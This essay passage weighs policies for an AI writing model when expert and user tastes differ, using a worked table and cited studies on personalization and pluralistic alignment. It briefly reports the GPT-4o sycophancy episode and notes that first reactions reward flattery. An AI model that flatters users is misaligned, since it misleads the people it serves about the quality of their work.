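Users gave draft A an average score of 5, which may combine the scores of two kinds of reader. Suppose 40 out of 100 users give it an 8 and the other 60 give it a 3, while everyone gives draft B a 7. The table shows the results of four policies, with an extra row for a personalized model that makes mistakes.

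| Policy | Users who get draft A | Users' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert taste throughout | 100 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| User taste throughout | 0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Personalized, always right | 40 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Personalized, right three times in four | 45 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Expert default, half of the 60 switch | 70 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

*Expert taste throughout* makes most sense when users have chosen it. People who pay for a fiction-writing course presumably want a model that judges their work as good editors would, even when they would rather hear praise. The conflict may also be smaller than the example suggests, since training on acclaimed authors' books made AI writing more popular with both expert and lay readers. In a general-purpose product, though, this policy leaves 60 people with a story they rate 3 and no way to choose another. Levinson's argument from masterworks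 doesn't justify that, because it gives people a reason to try what experts prefer, not a reason to deny them the alternative.

The best argument for *user taste throughout* is that users know what they want a piece of writing for and don't have to justify it to a software company. The policy also scores well in the table. But first reactions reward flattery, and the 40 people who would have loved draft A never find out that it was possible.

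Personalized models might serve both groups, doing for readers what Ross hoped well-matched critics would do. In *LiteraryTaste* (2025), John Joon Young Chung and colleagues had 60 people each pick the text they preferred in 100 pairs of short creative texts. People's preferences differed, and models predicted individuals' choices 75.8 percent of the time and the group's collective preferences 67.7 percent of the time. People's stated reading tastes were of limited use in predicting their choices.

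In the lighthouse example, a personalized model that guessed users' preferences correctly around 75 percent of the time would do worse than one that gave everybody draft B. Sending draft A to someone who prefers it gains one point compared with sending B, but sending it to someone who doesn't loses four. The personalized model would need to be right about 86 percent of the time to draw level. A more cautious system would send draft A only to users who were at least 80 percent likely to prefer it.

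Personalization also depends on having varied writing to learn from. If the drafts are all similar, no number of ratings will show which users would have preferred something different. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models did.

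Even an accurate personalized model could repeat the GPT-4o mistake, one user at a time. OpenAI saw cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so. A model that fitted Oliver's present taste perfectly would also seldom lead him to anything new.

An *expert default that users can change* gives people something good when they haven't expressed a preference, and leaves the final decision to them. Every model needs defaults. OpenAI argued in 2025 that defaults make a model's behavior more predictable, and many people who ask for a story don't mention style. But people often leave defaults alone. In the example, 50 of the 60 dissatisfied users would have to switch for this policy to match the average from giving everyone draft B, and they may not know that they can.

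Work on *pluralistic alignment*, which aims to build AI that serves people with differing values and tastes, offers a way around this. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer toward a particular outlook, and models whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. For a long story, presenting a range could be as simple as showing the opening paragraphs of both drafts and describing in a sentence how they differ. If each of the 100 users picked the draft she liked better, the average would be 7.4, the same as under perfect personalization, without anyone having to guess a user's taste. The model would then act roughly as a critic does, by recommending something to a person who can turn it down.

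Most users won't want to compare openings for a request as small as a birthday limerick, so a developer still has to pick a default for small requests. Delayed ratings are the best guide to that choice. If the 60 users who gave draft A a 3 tend to like similar stories more over time, the experts' choice, draft A, is a good initial default. If they still give such stories a 3 after a month, the default should be draft B, with draft A available to anyone who wants to try it.
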